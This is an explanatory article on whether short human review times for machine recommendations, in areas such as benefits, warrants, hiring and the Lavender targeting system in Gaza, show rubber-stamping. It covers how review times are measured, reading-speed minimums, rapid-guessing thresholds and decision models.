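# Review time per machine recommendation as a sign of rubber-stamping

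## What review time is and why it is read as a sign of rubber-stamping

Review time is how long a person spends on one machine recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. In many hospitals, insurance offices, technology companies and armies, software now marks a patch on an X-ray, suggests denying a claim, flags a post for removal or adds a name to a list of targets, and nothing happens until a reviewer accepts or rejects the suggestion. The reviewer's job is to catch the software's mistakes. Outsiders can rarely watch the review and often learn only how long it took, so review time has become common evidence in disputes over whether the reviewer really checked the recommendation.

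European data protection rules restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but the restrictions no longer apply once a person takes a meaningful part. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, pointed out that this gives companies an incentive to try to escape the rules by adding a person who agrees with everything and who carries the liability when something goes wrong. He called this arrangement "quasi-automation".

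A machine recommendation is any output of a computer system that a person must accept or reject. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without a check that could have led to its rejection. Genuine scrutiny is a check that could detect the errors the machine is likely to make and that can change the outcome. A reviewer may therefore agree with the machine after genuine scrutiny, and an hour spent reading the wrong document does not count as scrutiny.

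Scrutiny requires more than time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (for instance, not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Extra time mostly helps a reviewer learn enough to recognise a problem, and it does not help one who cannot overrule the system or open the underlying file.

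The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, studied employers who use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) describes a tool that scores each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which count in law as decisions by the machine alone, even though a person clicked the button. The manager may still have scrutinised the green candidates properly.

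Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should lead a person to question it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research that found this bias even where a person keeps formal authority. It is one of several causes of rubber-stamping. The hiring manager may have no particular faith in the scores but have four hundred applications to get through. A reviewer can also read a file slowly, notice something odd, and still defer to the software. Review time is therefore much better at detecting the hurried manager than the slow reader who defers.

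### Four numbers that pass for review time

A review time is usable only if its start and stop points are stated. Published figures often lack both, and the term is used for four different quantities.

| Quantity | What starts the clock | What stops it | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged time | The reviewer opens the item | The reviewer enters a decision | A measurement for each item |
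| Reported time | Whatever moment the reviewer has in mind | Likewise | A recollection, usually of a typical item |
| Allowed time | The start of a shift or task | Its end; the span is then divided by the items due | A limit on the average |
| Inferred time | The start of the period under study | Its end; staff hours are then divided by decisions made | An estimated mean |

Logged time is usually the most reliable measure, but it records how long a window was open, not how long the reviewer spent reading. It overstates review time if the reviewer stops to answer the telephone, and understates it if the reviewer discussed the case with a colleague beforehand or read the documents in another program. Some researchers try to exclude idle time. For example, *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, gives its clinical review times as "active reading".

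Reported time comes from people's accounts rather than from an instrument. One example is the account that Israeli officers spent about twenty seconds on each machine-generated target in Gaza. A reviewer who says "a minute" may mean the usual case, the quickest case, or the last look at a file that somebody else prepared. Readers of the interview can't ask which one the reviewer meant, so they have to guess.

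A quota or a deadline sets the allowed time. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants a lecturer's task, with 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, an average of 14.6 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Others chose the borderline cases, or the answers that were easy and pleasant to mark. A quota limits the average time per item but not how the reviewer spreads that time, so two people under the same quota can check in completely different ways.

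Review time can be inferred without the reviewers' cooperation. Suppose ten people work eight hours each and the office issues 2,400 decisions that day. They had 4,800 minutes in total, or an average of two minutes per decision. If they spent half the day in meetings, the average falls to one minute. If half the decisions went out with no human review, the rest got four minutes each. The uncertainty in the estimate comes entirely from the figures for staff time and the number of decisions reviewed.

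Figures for one task are also applied to others. Wagner cites a statement by Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He then argues that police are unlikely to have much longer to assess the output of a system that scores airline passengers for possible criminality. He may well be right, but the 12 seconds describe an ordinary border check, and he gives no timings for reviews of passenger scores.

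Review time can also be confused with turnaround time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report how long their staff take to review and fix a problem once an automated monitor has correctly flagged it. That measure includes the time the flag spends in a queue. During a surge of flags, each one can wait longer while a hurried reviewer spends less time on it, so a long turnaround is not evidence of careful review.

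### Means and medians

The mean review time is the total time divided by the number of items. The median is the time of the middle item when items are ordered from fastest to slowest. The two often differ because no review can take less than zero seconds, but a hard one can take hours.

The clinical review in *One note in three* covered 16 items in 44 minutes, a mean of 2.75 minutes per item. The median was 2.0 minutes, and times ranged from 24 seconds to 13.9 minutes. Without the slowest item, the mean falls to 2.0 minutes, the same as the median. For that item, the reader had to go through an entire consultation transcript to confirm that a diagnosis was missing, whereas findings that could be settled from the note and a supplied quotation took under 90 seconds. The spread therefore reflects case mix, the proportion of easy and hard items, at least as much as the reader's diligence.

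The gap between the mean and the median can be far wider. An office that approves nine items in 20 seconds each and spends half an hour on the tenth has a median of 20 seconds and a mean of 3 minutes 18 seconds. A critic could accurately quote the median and a spokesman the mean, but neither figure would show whether the office spent the half hour on the right item, which is what one would want to know. The hiring manager's average across all candidates might also look respectable even if the candidates marked red got only a glance.

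Reports sometimes confuse median and mean review times. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied how judges review police applications for search warrants and found a median review time of three minutes. The recommendation there comes from a police officer rather than a machine, but the timing problem is the same. KSL NewsRadio, reporting on the study in Utah, said judges took "an average of three minutes", which most people would understand as the mean. Multiplying a mean by the number of warrants gives the total review time, but multiplying a median does not. Three minutes times the roughly 33,000 warrants the station mentioned is 1,650 hours, and the real total could be a good deal higher if some warrants took an hour. The mistake matters most when someone compares a logged review time with one inferred from staff hours. Dividing staff hours by output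 always gives a mean, so comparing it with a logged median can create or hide a discrepancy that has nothing to do with how people worked.

### Why outsiders reach for the clock

Despite these problems, people rely on review time partly because it is easy to collect. Software that handles a queue of decisions can record when reviewers open and close each item, with no effort on their part.

A bigger reason is that critics can measure review time without knowing the right answer. A critic needs only two timestamps to show that a judge approved a warrant within a minute, but showing that the approval was wrong takes the application, the law on probable cause and probably a debate with another lawyer. With machine recommendations, the right answer may never be known. An employer, for example, does not learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

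Review time is also easy to understand. The Libertas Institute, a campaigning group, quotes a defence lawyer who told the *Salt Lake Tribune* that a magistrate who approves a warrant in under a minute is "not doing their due diligence". The reasoning is that some checks cannot be done in so little time. In *Pander Score* (2026), for example, the median annotator spent 49 seconds on items that take about 82 seconds to read at an ordinary pace.

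Pressure to work quickly is also a plausible reason for short review times to accompany rubber-stamping. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of a machine's output among the things that undermine oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that approval of each decision by a person "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Where managers push for volume, one would expect short review times, so finding them is at least weak evidence of that pressure. However, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which review time affects only indirectly.

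These advantages matter most in intelligence work. The evidence that would settle whether a nomination was sound is secret, the agency does not publish its error rates, and the person named may be dead or unreachable. But a former officer can say how long an approval took without exposing a source, and an outsider with a public tally of operations and a rough idea of the staffing can try to estimate the average time per approval. Researchers without better data fall back on evidence like this, as Wagner did in his work on passenger screening. He used the Frontex figure and conversations with people who knew the system, from which he concluded that an officer would hardly ever ignore a lead it produced.

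That scarcity is also a reason for caution. An entire argument can depend on one number because nothing else leaked, and the people able to supply that number, whether disaffected staff or official spokesmen, tend to have a view about what it should prove.

### What the agreement rate leaves open

Outsiders sometimes also obtain the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept unchanged. It seems a more direct test of rubber-stamping than review time. The first of Wagner's seven criteria for quasi-automation is how much time the operator has, and the last is whether the operator regularly overrules the machine. He writes that an operator who only very rarely disagrees very likely has insufficient agency.

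That holds for a machine that is often wrong. A very accurate machine deserves agreement, and a diligent reviewer will give it. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. Then

agreement rate = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

If a machine is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100% of the time, a gap of only two points. A reviewer who rejects 2% of items at random also agrees 98% of the time. Over a thousand recommendations, the perfect reviewer finds all 20 errors and the random one finds, on average, fewer than one. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the gap between the perfect reviewer and the one who never looks widens to twenty points, and the agreement rate starts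 to be informative.

Small samples make rubber-stamping even harder to detect. If a machine is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would still accept 50 recommendations in a row about 36% of the time, because the batch would contain no errors. Such a run is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

The warrant study has the same difficulty in real data. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges eventually approved 98% of applications. Careless judges would produce that figure, but so would careful police officers who know what judges want and hold back weak requests. The approval rate also depends on whether resubmissions are counted. Judges approved just over 93% of applications on first submission, so roughly one in twenty was approved only after a judge had first turned it back. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges did not read many warrants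 carefully, or in full, by comparing review times with the length and complexity of the documents, and the approval rate could not have supported that conclusion.

The ICO took a similar position in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is a reason to look for evidence of assessment, which might include review time, and a reviewer should be flagged only if that evidence is missing.

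An organisation that knows its machine's error rate has a better test for rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing that error rate with the rate at which reviewers override the machine, because an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The comparison still misses a reviewer who overrides the right number of recommendations but the wrong ones, and outsiders seldom know the machine's error rate.

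A reviewer's judgement can shift even while agreement and accuracy both look good. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment comparing decision aids that gave people a recommendation with aids that did not. The analysis separated sensitivity, how well a person tells good cases from bad, from the criterion, how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. Performance was the same across the designs, but people who saw no recommendation kept a cautious criterion, while those who saw one shifted theirs as they went along.

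## The logic of the inference: how long a real check must take

Some short review times need very little interpretation. If nobody can read a file in under a minute and the reviewer approved it after twenty seconds, the reviewer did not read the file. The argument runs in three steps:

1. A particular check takes at least a certain time, its minimum check time.
2. The reviewer spent less than that on the item.
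3. So the reviewer did not make that check.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so any dispute is about whether they are true. The first is that a real check takes at least as long as the critic claims, which anyone can test by timing one. The second is that the reviewer spent less time than that, which depends on the recorded time. If the record leaves out time the reviewer spent on the file, the argument can fail, because the actual review may have been long enough. Including interruptions in the record does not weaken the argument, because the actual review was then even shorter than recorded.

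This conclusion rules out only one check, reading the file. The reviewer may still have done a quicker check that could have led to a rejection, such as looking up one entry in a register. To show that the reviewer rubber-stamped the recommendation, a critic has to show that no check short enough to fit into the recorded time could have caught the errors the machine is likely to make.

Outsiders often have only an average review time, but it still limits the share of items that could have received a real check. If the mean review time is *μ* and the check takes at least *m*, that share cannot exceed *μ*/*m*, because a larger share would have taken more time than the reviewers spent. With a mean of 20 seconds and a minimum of 60, at most a third of the items received the check. If the median is 20 seconds, at least half did not.

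### Building a minimum from its parts

Reading is the largest part of the minimum time for most desk reviews. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Because long words slow people down, he adjusts the rate by multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the average number of letters per word in the text. His own article averages 5.1 letters per word, which gives an expected rate of about 215 words per minute, and official correspondence is unlikely to be easier to read.

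Roughly half of all readers are faster than average, however, so an average reading rate can't be used to set a minimum time. The table shows how long a 400-word file takes to read at different speeds.

| Pace | Words per minute | Time for 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a text, in one experiment that Brysbaert cites | 54 | 7 min 24 s |
| Average silent reading | 238 | 101 s |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 80 s |
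| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 37 s |
| Recognising words in laboratory conditions | about 1,200 | 20 s |

The scanning rate is an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver. The laboratory rate comes from *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate* (Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues, 2016), a study that flashed words in quick succession so that readers did not set their own pace. Readers approached 1,200 words per minute when the task tested only word decoding, and fell to 800 when there were more words than they could hold in short-term memory. No one reviews a file that way, so 1,200 is a generous upper limit. Anyone who approves 400 words of unfamiliar text in under 20 seconds has almost certainly not read all of it.

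In an invented example, software recommends stopping a family's housing benefit because it infers that they have moved out. The file contains 400 words of letters, two photographed documents and a link to the address register. An official reading at the average rate needs 101 seconds for the letters, plus about 5 seconds to open and look at each document and 15 for the register search, which makes 126 seconds in total. A fast reader with a quick computer might need 80 seconds for the letters, 2 for each document and 5 for the search. That makes 89 seconds, or 84 if the search runs while the official reads. The minimum should be the fast figure. If the office approved the recommendation in 40 seconds, nobody made the full check at an ordinary reading pace.

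The official could still have gone straight to the register, found the family at the same address and rejected the recommendation within 15 seconds. Whether that is genuine scrutiny depends on where the software goes wrong. If it misreads the register, the official will catch the mistake with a 15-second search. But if the register is out of date and the family's letters explain why, the official will repeat the error unless they read the letters. Estimating a minimum check time therefore requires some knowledge of the software's mistakes as well as a word count.

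Reading time also depends on the language. Brysbaert's average reading speeds are 181 words per minute for Arabic and 224 for Hebrew, but a 1,000-word English text is only about 822 words long in Arabic and 782 in Hebrew. A critic who counts the words of an English translation and then applies the Hebrew rate will overstate the reading time by more than a quarter. People also read more slowly in a second language. Dutch speakers reading English were 10 to 17 per cent slower in two studies, and the slowdown is much greater among less practised readers.

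The same arithmetic makes one example from the previous section weaker evidence of rubber-stamping. In *Pander Score*, the median annotator spent 49 seconds on a text that would take 82 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If that pace was around 240 words per minute, the annotator would have had to read at about 400 words per minute to finish. That is faster than most adults read but slower than Carver's rate for skimming, 450 words per minute. This suggests that the typical annotator skimmed the text or skipped parts of it, but it does not rule out every useful check.

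### Rapid guessing in computer-based tests

Educational testing has the best-developed method for spotting answers that came too quickly. In tests that do not count towards anything, some people answer without reading the question. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong showed in 2005 that this happens throughout such tests, and they took it as a sign of low motivation. Earlier work on timed, high-stakes tests had found rapid guessing mainly at the end, as time ran out. To measure effort, researchers set a time threshold for each question, treat any faster answer as a rapid guess, and calculate the share of each person's answers that were not rapid guesses.

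*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses a crude threshold of five seconds for every question, and describes a common rule that drops any student who guessed rapidly on more than 10% of them. A more popular approach sets the threshold at a fraction of the average time people take on each question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses 10% of the average, with a cap of ten seconds, because a threshold that low seldom flags someone who was really trying. A question that takes a minute on average gets a threshold of six seconds.

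That approach would fail in an office where hurrying is normal. If most reviewers approve recommendations in 20 seconds, the threshold falls to two seconds and nearly everyone passes. Oversight therefore needs a minimum time based on what the work requires, or a threshold based on the review times of people known to be checking properly.

Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, explain two other methods that use the whole spread of answer times. One assumes that the times form two overlapping humps, quick guesses and considered answers, and puts the threshold in the dip between them. The other sorts the answers from fastest to slowest and tracks the running share that are correct. Guesses should be right only at the chance rate, so the threshold is the last answer time at which the running share crosses that rate. Both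 methods rest on assumptions that can fail, and Holopainen and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that makes answer time most informative about the answers.

Accuracy can also validate a threshold, which is the most useful part of the method for judging rubber-stamping. On a question with four options, people who did not read it should be right about 25% of the time. If answers given faster than the threshold are right 60% of the time, many of those people were not guessing. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* applied this test to eleven questions. Only two had an identifiable threshold, at six and eight seconds, and these flagged one person and eight people respectively. Accuracy was decent on most questions even at short times, and the study concluded there was no clear rapid guessing.

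Chance level is approximate. In one study of four-option questions, people who guessed rapidly favoured the second option. They were right 33% of the time when that option was correct and 14% of the time when the last option was correct.

Even the best threshold misclassifies some answers, because the times of quick genuine answers and slow guesses overlap. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026), Holopainen's group simulated answers whose true type they knew. In one setting, a tenth of the answers were rapid guesses, which typically took two-thirds of a second, while considered answers typically took 1.8 seconds. The threshold with the fewest total errors still missed more than half of the guesses and wrongly flagged about one in two hundred considered answers. Real test questions take much longer, so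 the percentages will not carry over. The direction of the errors probably will, since other researchers have also found that most such thresholds miss guesses more often than they flag considered answers. A count of reviews below a strict threshold is therefore more likely to understate rubber-stamping than to exaggerate it.

The accuracy test needs adjusting for machine recommendations. A person who approves everything is right as often as the machine, which may be 98% of the time, so the 25% baseline does not apply. A better test compares how often a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations with how often they reject correct ones. If the reviewer is not looking, the two rates are equal (*c* equals *f* in the notation of the previous section). Suppose an office seeds the recommendations with known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers who decide in under ten seconds reject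 1% of the seeded errors and 1% of the sound recommendations, they are not checking. If they reject 70% of the errors, ten seconds is enough for that check and the threshold is wrong.

### Above the minimum, time shifts the odds

Once the review time exceeds the minimum, a genuine check was possible, and the clock can only make it more or less likely. How much more depends on how common such times are among cursory reviews and among genuine ones. In odds form,

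odds of a cursory review after seeing a fast time = odds before × P(fast | cursory) ÷ P(fast | genuine).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that "fast" means under 20 seconds, that 30% of an office's reviews are cursory, and that 90% of those are fast. If 30% of genuine reviews are fast too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. In a thousand reviews, 270 are cursory and fast and 210 are genuine and fast, so a fast review has a 56% chance of being cursory. If only 2% of genuine reviews are fast, the ratio is 45. There are still 270 fast cursory reviews but only 14 fast genuine ones, so the chance that a fast review is cursory rises to 95%.

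The observed time is the same in both cases, but the answer depends on how fast genuine reviews are, which critics rarely know and organisations rarely measure. It also depends on how common cursory reviews are assumed to be. If 5% of reviews are cursory, a fast one has a 14% chance of being cursory with the ratio of 3, and 70% with the ratio of 45. The minimum-time argument is the extreme case, in which no genuine review could be that fast. The starting odds then don't matter, provided that the estimated minimum is correct.

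Ten fast reviews in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds of rubber-stamping by 59,049 only if each review was fast for its own independent reason. If all ten files come from a desk that handles only simple renewals, the reviews will all be fast for the same innocent reason, and the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first.

### Three ways to be quick

The drift-diffusion model from psychology shows why a fast decision is ambiguous. As described in *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013), it treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each option, and the person chooses an option when the total reaches its boundary. The drift rate is how fast evidence pushes the total towards a boundary, and the distance between the boundaries is how much evidence the person requires.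 A starting point nearer one boundary is a bias towards that option before any evidence comes in. The model also includes a "non-decision time" for perceiving the item and pressing the button.

A reviewer can therefore decide quickly because the evidence is clear, the standard of proof is low, or the starting point was already close to "accept". *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* notes that a high drift rate can reflect an easy item or a capable person, so the first explanation covers two different situations.

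Put "reject" at 0 and "accept" at *a*, start the total at *z*, let *v* be the drift rate and set the noise to one unit per second. The probability of accepting, *P*, and the mean decision time, *T*, are then

*P* = (1 − exp(−2*vz*)) ÷ (1 − exp(−2*va*))

*T* = (*aP* − *z*) ÷ *v*

with *v* positive when the recommendation is correct and negative when it is wrong. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary reviewers whose machine is right 98% of the time. Each of the last three differs from the first in one respect.

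| Reviewer | *v* | *a* | *z* | Mean time | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct ones rejected | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary files | 0.3 | 12 | 6 | 19 s | 2.7% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Careful, clear files | 0.6 | 12 | 6 | 10 s | 0.07% | 0.07% | 98% |
| Low standard of proof | 0.3 | 7.44 | 3.72 | 10 s | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Leaning towards "accept" | 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 10 s | 16% | 0.4% | 98% |

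Three of the reviewers average ten seconds. The one with clear files and the one leaning towards "accept" also have the same agreement rate, but the first lets through almost no errors and the second about one in six. An outsider who knew only the mean time and the agreement rate could not tell these two apart. Timing wrong and correct recommendations separately would help, because the leaning reviewer averages 23 seconds on wrong ones and 10 on correct ones, while the reviewer with clear files averages 10 on both. But this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

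These numbers illustrate the logic and do not predict how long anyone will take to review a benefits file. Psychologists mostly fit such models to quick, single-step judgements repeated hundreds of times. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) did this for advice on X-rays. Its 46 online volunteers saw X-rays of limbs with the advice "fractured" or "not fractured", attributed either to an AI system or to other participants, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was wrong about a third of the time.

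Volunteers took 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled as AI than over human advice. Van Maanen and colleagues compared eight versions of an accumulation model and concluded that people demanded more evidence, rather than finding the advice harder to weigh or starting out less inclined to agree. The drift rates, which measure how fast evidence accumulates, did not differ by source. A second experiment, which attributed the human advice to radiologists, pointed the same way, but the delay was smaller, at 47 milliseconds, and the estimates were less certain.

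They also inferred that people tended to agree with advice from either source, an effect 5 to 30 times larger than the extra caution towards AI. In the first experiment, when the advice was wrong, volunteers needed much less evidence to agree than to disagree. But the size of this gap depended on whether the advice was right, and with correct advice in the second experiment the gap reversed. A tendency that is supposed to exist before anyone looks at the image would not be expected to vary this way, so the estimate may also reflect something else.

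*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the accuracy of a person who takes advice from an AI system. It finds that a tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and worsens them when the person is more accurate. But a reviewer's job is usually to catch the machine's errors, and the reviewer in the table who tends to accept does badly at that despite a good overall record.

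### Innocent explanations for a short time

When a review time is short but not impossibly short, there are several possible explanations besides rubber-stamping. Most of these other explanations leave some evidence that an investigator could ask for.

A queue made up mostly of easy items, such as duplicate invoices or obviously broken bones, will produce short review times even from conscientious reviewers. Comparing times across items of differing difficulty helps distinguish these reviewers from rubber-stampers. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on simple files and four minutes on complicated ones is adjusting to their difficulty, whereas spending 15 seconds on every file is harder to explain as careful review.

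Expertise can shorten a check, because an experienced official knows that the answer is usually in the second letter and reads 60 words where a newcomer reads 400. The expert must still wait for documents to open and look at the relevant facts, so the minimum time is lower but still above zero. Good software can have a similar effect. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people trying to identify a hostile ship took an average of about 16 steps with an automated aid and 20 without, and were more accurate with it. Yet among people using the aid, those who took more steps still tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.37). A drop in review time after software is introduced may therefore be a real saving, but it is more suspicious when a reviewer is faster than colleagues using the same software.

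Sometimes the scrutiny happened before the final approval. An analyst may spend an hour on the file, and a manager who has read the analyst's note may then approve it in ten seconds. Those ten seconds measure only the sign-off. This explanation is often true but easy to claim. It holds only if the analyst could have stopped the recommendation and was not simply gathering reasons to support it, and if the file did not change between the analyst's review and the manager's approval.

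Scrutiny can also come later, through an appeal or a second review, but under the definition used here it counts only if it can still change the outcome. An office can restore a benefit with back payment, although the family may have gone without rent money in the meantime. A deportation or a strike on a building cannot be undone in the same way.

Reviewers can also check a sample of recommendations to estimate how often the machine is correct, without checking each one they approve. Suppose an office examines 200 recommendations thoroughly, finds 10 errors, and then approves a list of 4,000 in a few seconds each. The sample puts the error rate at about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 9%. The office can expect around 200 wrong approvals on the list, and perhaps as many as 360, but it can't tell which ones they are. Reviewers reportedly used this method to check machine-generated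 targets in Gaza.

Checking a sample, however thoroughly, leaves every other item unexamined. The results can lead the office to reject the machine or demand a better one, but not to reject a particular recommendation outside the sample. This is acceptable for batches of screws, because a bad screw is cheap to replace. People can reasonably disagree about whether an organisation may make a given decision at a known error rate. The organisation should debate that openly and not describe sampled approvals as individual review.

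Finally, the recorded time may be wrong. Reviewers sometimes open twenty files in separate windows, read them all, and then click "approve" twenty times in a minute. If the software starts timing each item when the previous decision goes in, it will record about three seconds per file for half an hour's work. In the quantum computing survey, students could leave the page while the clock ran, which inflates times. That error can hide a rapid guess but can't make a slow answer look rapid. Knowing whether a clock overstates or understates times is often enough to decide whether a short time means anything.

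### Long times are weak evidence too

A reviewer who takes five minutes has not necessarily checked the recommendation. Brysbaert describes an experiment that tracked students' eyes as they studied a text and then had them write a summary. The largest group read straight through at 231 words per minute and scored 77%. A second group also read straight through, but at 133 words per minute, and scored 66%, the lowest score of any group. The students who wrote the best summaries, scoring 83%, read at about the same pace as the lowest-scoring group, roughly 130 words per minute, but kept returning to the headings and to the places where the text introduced or summed up a topic.

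A slow reviewer may also be hesitating without learning anything. The volunteers in van Maanen's experiments took longer over advice labelled as coming from AI, but the extra care did not make them accumulate evidence any faster, and in the first experiment the proportion of advice they accepted did not change.

A long review time is less reassuring the more often cursory reviews are slow. In the earlier example, where 10% of cursory reviews and 70% of genuine ones last longer than 20 seconds, a slow review has only a 6% chance of being cursory, down from 30% before its length is known. If reviewers learn that their manager is timing them, some may leave the file open while they do something else. If half of cursory reviews become slow as a result, the chance that a slow review is cursory rises to 23%, and long times lose most of their value as reassurance.

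## Testimony: the report of twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer known only as B. said he had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a computer system marked as a possible target in Gaza. Outsiders have no log to compare this time with. His account is more useful than the time alone because it also describes what he did in those seconds.

B. was one of six officers who spoke to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham published their accounts in *'Lavender'* (2024), which appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language one. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand involvement with the use of AI to generate targets. +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage relies on the same witnesses.

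### How Lavender fits into a strike

The officers called the system Lavender. It gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army gave it information about known members, and it looks for similar features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features for a similar machine: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often.

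Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said the list held 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing because it depended on the rating officers chose. Most of those marked were thought to be junior members.

Before the war, an officer who wanted to put someone on the list had to "incriminate" them, which meant cross-checking the evidence that the person was a senior member, finding their home and contact details, and working out when they would be at home. Officers could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be killed at home, whatever their rank, and the list became far too long to check by hand.

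Lavender passes its results to other systems that coordinate and time strikes, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, explains in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. According to the officers, Lavender marked a junior target, an officer made a brief check, and tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" raised an alert when the target entered his family's home. The army also compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a limit. The 20 seconds B. reported cover only the officer's check.

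### What the check could catch

The check was meant to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was there by mistake. B. said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value" beyond being a stamp of approval.

Twenty seconds is long enough to recognise a man's voice, so the minimum-time argument gives no reason to think that B. skipped the check he was supposed to make. The problem is that the check could find very little. The table compares it with the kinds of mistake the officers described. The last column, on what a reviewer would need, is an inference and not part of the testimony.

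| Mistake | Caught by checking for a man? | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The target's wife now has his phone | Probably | Nothing more |
| His son, his brother or another man now has it | No | An older recording of the target's voice, or a photograph of whoever has the phone |
| The man shares a name and nickname with a militant | No | Family, age or address details for both men |
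| The man is a police officer or civil defence worker with similar contacts | No | Evidence of what he actually does |
| The man is a militant's relative | No | Evidence about him rather than his family |

According to B., phones that had passed to another man accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Listening to the new owner for an hour would not have exposed the mistake if the only question was whether he sounded male. The voice check was genuine scrutiny for women on the list, since it could lead to a rejection, but for men it was rubber-stamping and would have been even if B. had taken ten minutes. The sources said officers did not have to find out why the machine had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

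A different check might have caught some of these mistakes. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, describes soldiers obtaining live photographs of suspects in their homes and using facial recognition to compare them with the Lavender database. Doing this before a strike on a junior target could show that his brother was carrying the phone. B. did not mention this check, and the summary does not establish which targets were checked this way. A facial match is also a machine recommendation unless a person compares the faces.

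### The sample that came first

B. said that officers had checked more thoroughly at first. According to the sources, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Because of that result, the army approved general use of the lists about two weeks into the war. From then on, officers in effect had to treat a marking as an order.

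The case for this arrangement is that a few hundred careful checks measure how often the machine is wrong, whereas a tired officer going through thousands of files may not reduce the errors much. B. made a version of this argument, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Another source said the army dealt with mistakes statistically, so an officer could proceed without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person.

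But, like any sampled check, this one could change only the decision to use Lavender. For people outside the sample, checking the machine instead of each person amounted to removing scrutiny. A 90% success rate also leaves many mistakes. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly identified, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

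Even that range assumes that the sample represents everyone marked later, and there are good reasons to doubt that. When officers lowered the threshold, Lavender added people with lower ratings, who were presumably more likely to be mistakes. B. said that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in civil defence staff and police officers. A sample taken in October also can't detect errors that arise later, such as when a man gives his phone to his brother in November.

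It is also unclear what "right" meant. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally broad definition when they checked the sample, they would have counted a marked ministry clerk as a correct identification.

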